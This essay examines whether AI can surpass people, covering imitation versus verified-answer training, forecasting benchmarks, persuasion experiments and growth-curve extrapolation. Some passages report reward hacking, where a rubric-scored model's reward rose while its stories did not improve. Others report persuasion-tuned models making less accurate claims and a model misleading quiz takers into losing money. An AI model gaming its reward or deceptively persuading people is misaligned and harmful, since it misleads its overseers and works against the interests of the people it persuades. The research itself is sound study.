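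Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained the same small model in two ways, using 5,000 math examples for each. Learning from checked answers raised its score on a standard set of problems from 71.6% to 79.8%, while imitating written solutions lowered it to 65.8%. On harder competition problems the two methods did about equally well, raising the score from 7.7% to 14.3% and 14.8%, so learning from checked answers is not always better. But it does not limit a system to the human level, and AI systems trained partly in this way have since proved theorems that no person had.

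Learning from results has its own limits. A model that never reaches a right answer has no successes to learn from, which is one reason developers usually begin with imitation. The checker can also be wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes tasks in which the reference solution and the checker shared a mistake, so the checker rejected every correct answer. The same report notes that many scientific goals, such as making a program faster or a material more conductive, have a scale instead of a right answer. Such a scale can reward improvement well past the best human result.

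### When human judgment is the only standard

The imitation argument is much stronger for skills like writing fiction or giving advice. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks as having many good answers, several requirements to meet at once, and no automatic check of overall quality. If people's opinions are the only standard, it is unclear what exceeding people would mean or what signal could train a machine to do it.

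On some tasks, AI cannot surpass humans collectively because human judgment defines the correct answer. Cunningham's example is the meaning of a sentence, which depends on how people understand it. Content moderation is similar if the correct decision is whatever most raters choose. A model could still outperform every individual rater, for example by agreeing with the majority on 95% of posts when each rater agreed on 85%. The majority would score higher than the model only because its own decisions count as the correct answers.

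A machine could write better fiction than humans, as judged by human readers, because judging a story is easier than writing one. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked several AI models and graduates of leading US writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. Twenty-eight readers with the same training as the human writers and 516 other college-educated readers judged the passages without knowing which were human. When the models had only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the other readers preferred the AI writing.

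The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the authors. Now both groups preferred the machine's writing, with an estimated probability of 58% for the trained readers and 70% for the others. So a system that learned by imitation beat expert human imitators. But nobody compared its writing with the authors' own, and a good page is much easier to write than a good novel. The first round also shows that the result can depend on which readers do the judging.

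Practice on checkable problems can take a machine only so far. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, math training raised the small model's score on a test of open-ended conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on conversations, with a reward from a program that predicts human preferences, raised it to 61.2%. Another language model judged the test, so the scores are only a proxy for human opinion.

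A predicted preference is also easier to exploit than a math checker. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found that when a small model learned to write stories scored against a fixed list of criteria, its reward kept rising after the stories stopped improving. Comparing the model's stories in pairs and adding a new criterion every 100 training steps worked better. Three professional annotators preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

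The judge during that training was a frozen copy of the original model. So a judge doesn't have to write better than its student to help the student improve, which removes one version of the objection. But the trained model's stories were compared with its own earlier ones, not with human writers' work. Better judges also don't remove the problem of incomplete criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that in medical and scientific question-answering, strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the list of criteria and the original model when they didn't.

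Another possible training signal is how a whole community later responds to a piece of work. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had received more citations. Training raised their larger main model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, and the model did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. They then used the predictions to train a model that proposes research ideas. Citations reflect fashion as well as quality, so a model trained this way may partly learn what is popular.

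People still contribute a lot to some work of this kind. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent designed tests for other AI agents. Working alone, it produced a test so easy that Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. With detailed human direction, it produced one on which Opus scored 65.9. That test also passed quality checks, which were needed because a broken test produces low scores too. These were single runs on different topics, and Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

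The best remaining version of the imitation argument is that if human approval is the only reward, training can't favor a quality that no human judge can detect. Improvement would stop at the limit of what people can recognize, or training would drift towards work that merely impresses them. This limits the method, but it doesn't keep humans ahead. People can recognize better work than most of them can produce, and if human work were better in a way that nobody could ever detect, no test would show people ahead.

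Some differences that judges miss show up in later results, and a machine could learn from those too. But a skill like peacemaking produces few such results for either machines or people to learn from. People can often learn from far fewer examples than present language models need, so they could stay ahead at such skills for a long time.

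## Forecasting and persuasion: tasks where chance may set the limit

If people already perform a skill about as well as chance allows, machines can match them but can't do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI can far outperform people at chess, but think few real-world tasks leave so much room to improve on human performance. In many other tasks, they argue, the unavoidable error is high and people already come close to that minimum. They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

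In this prediction, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with a high human standard, especially teams of trained people with simple automated tools. They don't offer a proof. Their essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, sets out a worldview and includes predictions so that readers can check it against events. They also say they aren't claiming that AI progress will stop. But if they are right that irreducible error causes this limit, the limit is permanent.

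Since chance limits people too, the result would be a lasting tie, as in tic-tac-toe, rather than a human lead. A tie would still be an important exception to the idea that machines will pull far ahead at everything that matters. The blogger Scott Alexander usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) he writes that he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation.

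### Splitting a forecaster's error in two

The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

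Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster says q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² measures the forecaster's error and is zero when the forecast q equals p. The term p(1 − p) remains whatever the forecast is. If p is 70%, p(1 − p) is 0.21, and a forecast of 50% or 90% adds 0.04 because it is 20 points off. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that p(1 − p) is large for geopolitical events and that trained people have already made (p − q)² small.

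The formula makes p(1 − p) look like a property of the event, but it also depends on what the forecaster knows. Imagine a large number of elections, of which the incumbent wins 70%:

| What the forecaster knows | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents win 70% of these elections | 70% every time | 0.21 |
| The same, plus a local poll for each election | 95% in half of them, 45% in the other half | about 0.15 |
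| The final count | 100% or 0% | 0 |

The polls separate the safe incumbents from the vulnerable ones. Incumbents still win just as often, but knowing which ones are vulnerable removes almost a third of the forecasting error that looked irreducible without polls.

Some uncertainty may remain after any amount of research, because small accidents can have large political consequences and nobody can collect enough detail to foresee them years ahead. This uncertainty is surely smaller for an election next month than for one in 2040, but nobody has measured how large it is for next month's election.

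Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore holds only if trained people make good use of the information they have and there is little useful information left for a machine to find. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives reasons to doubt the second condition. He is an experienced forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, and a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Still, reading more helps only if the sources contain something that changes the odds, and two examples can't show how often they do.

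The history of forecasting research is another reason for caution about concluding that chance sets the limit. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' political and economic predictions and reported in 2005 that they were barely better than a dart-throwing chimpanzee's. Tetlock then found a group of much better forecasters, whom he called superforecasters, so at least part of the experts' error was reducible.

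### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a test called ForecastBench that compares AI systems with superforecasters. All questions are about the future, so no model can have seen the answers in training. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the test's data and code, describes the design. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions" from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or submit probabilities. For these, forecasters also see the platform's probability from ten days before the deadline.

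The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have answered other sets since then, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it does this by subtracting the market's Brier score.

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that superforecasters were still ahead of AI by 0.017 Brier points in January 2026. The best AI score had improved by 0.015 over the previous year. Extending that trend gave parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Many people expected AI to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey from the same winter in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member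 of the public by 2033.

AI systems reached parity with superforecasters four months before the central projection. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with a small lead for either side, though the institute says they fit parity better than a machine lead. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before.

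By October the two sides were almost exactly level. Harford gives the scores on the test's own index, which equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so that higher is better. The last column converts them back:

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialized AI | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |
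| Always answering 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

These numbers can't show how close anyone is to the limit, because different mixes of chance and human error can produce the same score. If superforecasters were already at the limit, the questions would be about as uncertain as events with an 11% chance of happening, since 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 0.097. If the questions were more predictable than that, the rest of the score would be human error.

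### Objections to the parity finding

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is the most detailed reply to the July result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound.

Its main criticism is that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline still dates from 2024. Because people and current systems answered different questions, comparing them depends on adjusting for difficulty, and the institute admits that this adjustment grows less reliable with time. Dominus also found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, even though their forecasts hadn't changed, because the index depends on the whole pool of questions and that pool had become harder. But when Dominus checked whether the particular mix of questions the superforecasters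 answered had distorted their result, it found almost no effect. The adjustment therefore probably didn't produce the parity, at least on market questions.

A new human baseline would be more convincing than any adjustment. The institute announced another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in mid-October that the institute was still gathering the forecasts.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. It cites randomized trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams. But the human score is the median of many people's forecasts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that a crowd's median is usually more accurate than a single member, which makes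 it harder for a single model to beat. So the superforecasters' individual errors partly canceled out, as they would in a team, but they couldn't learn from one another's arguments.

The objection about copying is harder to assess. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had an almost perfect correlation (0.994) with the market prices it had seen. Cassi's system also uses the market price. According to Bastani and colleagues, when the system's forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

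Dominus calculated that simply submitting the market price would have earned an index of 70.9 on market questions. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Of 527 forecasters with enough data to test, 442 did significantly worse than the price. But the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so copying the price can't explain the top results. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some mentioned it in their reasoning. Dominus warns that neither lead over the market is secure, because a couple of the 527 forecasters would probably appear to beat the price by luck.

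On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that now have answers, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. If that difference is real, some of the market's error was avoidable, even though a market pools the knowledge of many people. The copying problem also means that a machine that starts from a human price and adjusts it slightly will tend to score near the human level, whether or not that level is close to the limit. Good Judgment doesn't draw this conclusion.

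According to Good Judgment's summary, the Financial Times separately tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they held their forecast at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. That is a small advantage on any one decision (a 92% forecast scores only 0.0064 Brier points worse than a 100% forecast when the event happens), and the Fed schedules only eight decisions a year.

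Finally, Good Judgment objects to the questions. One market question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which isn't what governments pay forecasters to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor could make the same objection, since a score that mixes elections with sports and share prices is not a very direct test of a prediction about geopolitics.

### Professionals against bots

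Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a comparison that avoids the frozen baseline. In each round, it puts about a hundred questions to both ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, and a field of AI forecasting programs, or bots. The professionals get three days per question and can discuss it with one another. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median, and does the same for the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions.

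The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots gave 70% to an event that happened and the professionals gave 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.8) ≈ −13.4. Zero means the teams did equally well. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the averages up to spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the latest round:

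| Round | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6, as implied by the p-value of 0.935 |

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%.

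The bots made no visible progress for four rounds. Metaculus wrote in 2025 that there was "no clear trend emerging", and the results could have been taken as evidence of a ceiling well below the human level. Then most of the gap disappeared. Metaculus points out that the intervals are wide, so the bots' true level might have been about −15 throughout the first four rounds. The improvement may also have been steadier than it looks in the table, because the bots were not compared with professionals between mid-2025 and January 2026. Part of the improvement came from better bot design. In the second quarter of 2025, a simple bot that gave a single prompt to a standard model finished second out of 96, while in spring 2026 the best such bot finished 18th out of 173.

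Some professionals still outscored every individual bot, but their number fell from nine of the ten in spring to four in summer. The bots' team result depends partly on averaging, since the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals in spring. Averaging more bots helps only up to a point. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer because the weaker ones lowered its score.

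Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot came third. In July, Alexander reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the Cup for the first time. But luck plays a large part over fifty questions. The bot that came third in spring had fallen to 40th partway through the summer contest.

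Machines may be further ahead when measured by profit. The founder of one company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander thinks such profits owe a lot to speed. A person might need hours to find and analyze one mispriced bet, while an AI can work through hundreds of markets a week. An AI could therefore be superhuman at earning money from forecasts even if none of its individual forecasts were better than an expert's.

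### What would separate the two views

Both sides should have expected machines to match the best people at some point. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, machines will stop there, but if they are wrong, 2026 may simply be when machines reached that level on the way to passing it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or about to be. For forecasting that is premature, because nobody has shown that machines beat a team of trained people by a meaningful margin.

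In July 2026, Alexander proposed treating the next two years as the test. If AI reaches the top human level and levels off, he writes, there may be something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too, at least for the near future. If it keeps improving far beyond the best people, he writes, we should expect the same in other skills. He thinks the answer will start to become clear within a year and should be decisive after two.

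That test needs a definition of "meaningfully", which Narayanan and Kapoor don't give. One reasonable yardstick is the gap between ordinary people and superforecasters on ForecastBench, which is about six index points. A machine that far above the superforecasters would score 75, equivalent to a Brier score of 0.0625 compared with their 0.097. A reliable lead of one point would make a machine superhuman in the strict sense, but Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say they had predicted it.

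The existing results already suggest that at least some room is left. Two forecasters who have the same information and are both at the limit must give the same probability on every question. The professionals and the bots did not. In spring 2026 their average scores were close, but the width of the interval implies that the score varied by about 18 points from one question to the next. That is what happens when one team typically gives the outcome about a fifth more probability than the other. When two forecasts q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> differ, the Brier score of their average is always better than the average of their Brier scores:

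Brier score of the average forecast = average of the two Brier scores − (q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub>)² / 4

So if the teams are equally accurate overall and disagree, the average of their forecasts will be more accurate than either team's. The gain is small. When they disagree by 12 percentage points, averaging improves the score by 0.0036, or about 4% of a typical superforecaster's score. But this is the minimum gain available from combining what the two teams know, and it requires no new research.

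A plateau at the human level wouldn't prove Narayanan and Kapoor right either. Bots that rely on market prices and human commentary could stop improving there because of that reliance, which is a limit of their method. The evidence would be stronger if systems with different sources and designs converged on the same probabilities for each question, and nothing anyone added made them more accurate.

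Even agreement between forecasters can be hard to interpret. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. These may be the best estimates anyone can make, or all three may rest on similar reports and contain similar mistakes. Nobody can score them until 2040.

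Some shared errors clearly aren't due to chance. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. One such surprise could be bad luck, but errors in the same direction year after year belong in the (p − q)² term, which better judgment can reduce. This doesn't refute the prediction, because AI progress isn't geopolitics, but it shows that superforecasters aren't necessarily near the limit on every subject.

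AI also hasn't yet reached parity on every kind of forecast. A conditional question asks how one event would change the chance of another, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the risk of a stock market crash. The answers are often more useful to a government than a plain prediction. About a year before Alexander's November post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. To study cause and effect, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Real events can't be replayed this way, so machines and people both get little feedback on their causal forecasts.

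### Persuasion

Persuasion has no counterpart to the formula for the Brier score. Some listeners won't change their minds whatever anyone says, which sets a ceiling, but nobody knows where it is or how close a good salesperson comes to it. Experiments can compare machines with people and show whether machines are still improving.

For *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with either another person or the language model GPT-4. Some of the debaters, human and machine, received basic facts about their opponent, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without the facts, there was no clear difference between GPT-4 and people. The human debaters were ordinary participants,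 so the result is weak evidence about trained persuaders.

Two large experiments by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues give conflicting evidence on whether AI persuasion is near a ceiling. *Scaling Language Model Size Yields Diminishing Returns for Single-Message Political Persuasion* (2025) tested messages from 24 models on about 26,000 people. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, which is roughly what we would expect near a ceiling. Most of the difference seemed to come from whether a model could write a coherent message on the topic at all.

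But those were single written messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. A limit on how persuasive one message can be evidently doesn't apply to a conversation. The same changes also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

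Strong political loyalties are harder to shift. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is a small change but larger than the usual effect of political advertisements.

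None of these experiments tests what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because changing an opinion about a policy or a candidate isn't acting against your own interest. The closest test is *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues. More than 1,200 people took part, and those who took a quiz earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and pushed them towards a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers followed the model's advice about 8 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' advice. When the advice was wrong, human persuaders lowered the share of correct answers by about 8 points compared with people who took the quiz alone, and the model lowered it by about 15.

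The people whom the model misled lost money by listening to it, so it did persuade them to act against their own interest, and it did so better than paid human persuaders. But they lost only small sums on quiz questions, and people may be much more careful when they could lose their savings. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard but no special training, while the prediction is about trained humans. A fairer test would compare a model with professional salespeople or negotiators, with enough money at stake to put the listeners on their guard.

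## What growth curves say about where progress stops

Growth that is about to stop and growth that will continue for decades can look the same for a long time, which makes it hard to forecast AI progress from the shape of a graph. Alexander's two-year test for AI forecasters amounts to checking whether a line on a graph flattens near the human level, and people read graphs of AI progress this way for many skills. If the line flattens, they conclude that humans will keep their remaining leads, and if it climbs steeply, that humans will soon lose them.

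### Two curves with the same beginning

When growth is exponential, a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period:

y = A e<sup>kt</sup>

Here A is the value at time 0 and k is the growth rate. The doubling time is about 0.69/k. A logistic curve starts in nearly the same way but levels off:

y = L / (1 + e<sup>−k(t − t<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

L is the ceiling. The inflection point, t<sub>0</sub>, is where the curve reaches half of L and its yearly gains stop growing and begin to shrink. Long before t<sub>0</sub>, the exponential term under the line is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. Leaving out the 1 gives

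y ≈ (L e<sup>−kt<sub>0</sub></sup>) × e<sup>kt</sup>

This is plain exponential growth, with the part in brackets as A. Early measurements can tell us A and k, but not L, because a low ceiling nearby and a high ceiling far away produce the same A. Here are two logistic curves with k = 1, next to an exponential:

| t | L = 100, t<sub>0</sub> = 5 | L = 1,000, t<sub>0</sub> = 7.3 | Exponential, A = 0.675 |
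|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 27 | 36 | 37 |
| 5 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 8 | 95 | 668 | 2,012 |
| 12 | 99.9 | 991 | about 110,000 |

At t = 2 the logistic curves differ by about 5%, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI, but one levels off ten times higher than the other. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only 2.3 units of time (the natural logarithm of 10). A small error in predicting when a curve will bend can therefore lead to a very large error in predicting its ceiling.

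Sometimes we know L, the curve's upper limit, from information other than the curve itself. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are in the population, for example, but nobody has a number like that for skill at translation or diplomacy.

"Every exponential becomes an S-curve" is a common and correct reply to graphs of AI progress, since nothing physical grows forever. But it doesn't show where progress will level off, or whether that will be below the human level. Chess programs must have a ceiling too, but their ratings have already passed Magnus Carlsen's.

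### How long an unexplained trend should last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts that all exponentials end but argues that people are bad at guessing when. United Nations demographers kept predicting that birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to level off. Alexander chose these examples because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. He also describes the airspeed record, which did stop rising and has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976.

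Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For people who don't understand the cause, he recommends using Lindy's law and expecting a process to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote, and calculates a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

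To get that number, suppose we come across the trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed, f, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A seven-year-old trend then has a total lifetime of 7/f years, and it will last at least s more years if f is no greater than 7/(7 + s). So

P(at least s more years) = 7 / (7 + s)

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. The probability of lasting at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of an earlier end. For seven more years, the probability is one half.

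The median is therefore seven more years. Alexander also writes that we might expect the trend to continue for seven more years "on average", but the mean of this distribution is infinite because the probability of the trend lasting longer falls so slowly. There is a 10% chance of at least 63 more years and a 1% chance of at least 693.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began, and on which trend we mean. Our World in Data, using a database from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI also finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The same formula gives very different results for the three trends:

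| Trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training computation since 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| Alexander's "scaling era" since 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in the Capabilities Index since April 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, which arguably favors the last row. But a change of shape can be a speed-up, as it was in 2024. If the faster growth ended, progress might simply return to its 2022 pace, and machines would take longer to pass people.

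It is also unclear whether a trend's age tells us how much longer it will last. A radioactive atom that has survived seven years is no more durable than a new one, and a person of 90 doesn't have an even chance of reaching 180. Lindy's law works for things whose survival so far is evidence that they are robust, and we can't know whether AI progress is one of them without knowing something about its causes. People also write about a trend when it has become spectacular, which may be late in its life, rather than at a random moment.

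Alexander says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI, and he offers the rule only for someone who treats AI as a complete mystery. The rule works as a warning against confidence that the curve is flattening right now, but it gives no information about the level at which progress will stop.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

The graph at the center of this argument comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a scale based on how long a task takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, at a task that takes people time t:

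p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

The number β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long the model runs, and models usually finish much faster than people.

Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no built-in maximum. To see why that matters, imagine a test made up entirely of one-hour tasks, a model whose horizon doubles every four months, and β = 1:

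| Month | Time horizon | Score on the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 50% | |
| 4 | 2 hours | 67% | 17 points |
| 8 | 4 hours | 80% | 13 points |
| 12 | 8 hours | 89% | 9 points |
| 16 | 16 hours | 94% | 5 points |
| 20 | 32 hours | 97% | 3 points |

The gains shrink from 17 points to 3 even though the horizon doubles each time. If h grows exponentially, p follows a logistic curve whose 100% ceiling comes from the definition of a percentage. A score can also flatten below 100% because some questions are broken, like the SWE-bench problems whose tests rejected correct solutions. Near the top, the failure rate is more informative, and it falls by almost half at each of the last steps in the table.

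METR reported in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time for the whole period at 196 days, a little over six months. The recent pace is faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling every three and a half months or so. The values for 2025 and early 2026 show how quickly the numbers rose:

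| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The 2025 figures down to GPT-5 come from METR's original tasks, as quoted in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The last two come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Her forecast was already higher than the long-run trend implied, and Opus 4.6 got halfway there by February, so straight-line extrapolation can also underestimate progress.

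The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which put a practical limit on a scale that has no upper limit in theory.

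METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needed judgment.

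METR's choices affect some of these measurements more than others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, an error that large shifts the date when machines reach a given horizon by only about five months.

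Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI ability has equal units, so nobody can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially. If we plotted the logarithm of the time horizon, the same data would show steady linear growth. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found evidence of unequal units in 228 of METR's tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This flat stretch can't explain the recent growth, since o3 was already past it in April 2025, but it is a reason not to read too much into the exact shape of the curve.

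### A logistic fit and what happened next

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's values for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, so on this reading the slowdown had begun eight months before the paper was published.

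The logistic curve fitted better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, or a typical miss of about 5 minutes compared with about 18. But a logistic curve has an extra adjustable number, L, which helps it fit any set of points. METR also fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% miss counts equally for weak and strong models. When errors are measured in minutes, a 20% miss hardly counts for a model with a horizon of a few seconds, so the comparison mostly reflects the last few points. Ge and colleagues warn that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

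A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so we can work out roughly what ceiling the fit implies. The models released just before and after the inflection point in June 2025 were o3 and Grok 4, with horizons of 92 and 110 minutes. Doubling those gives a ceiling of between three and four hours.

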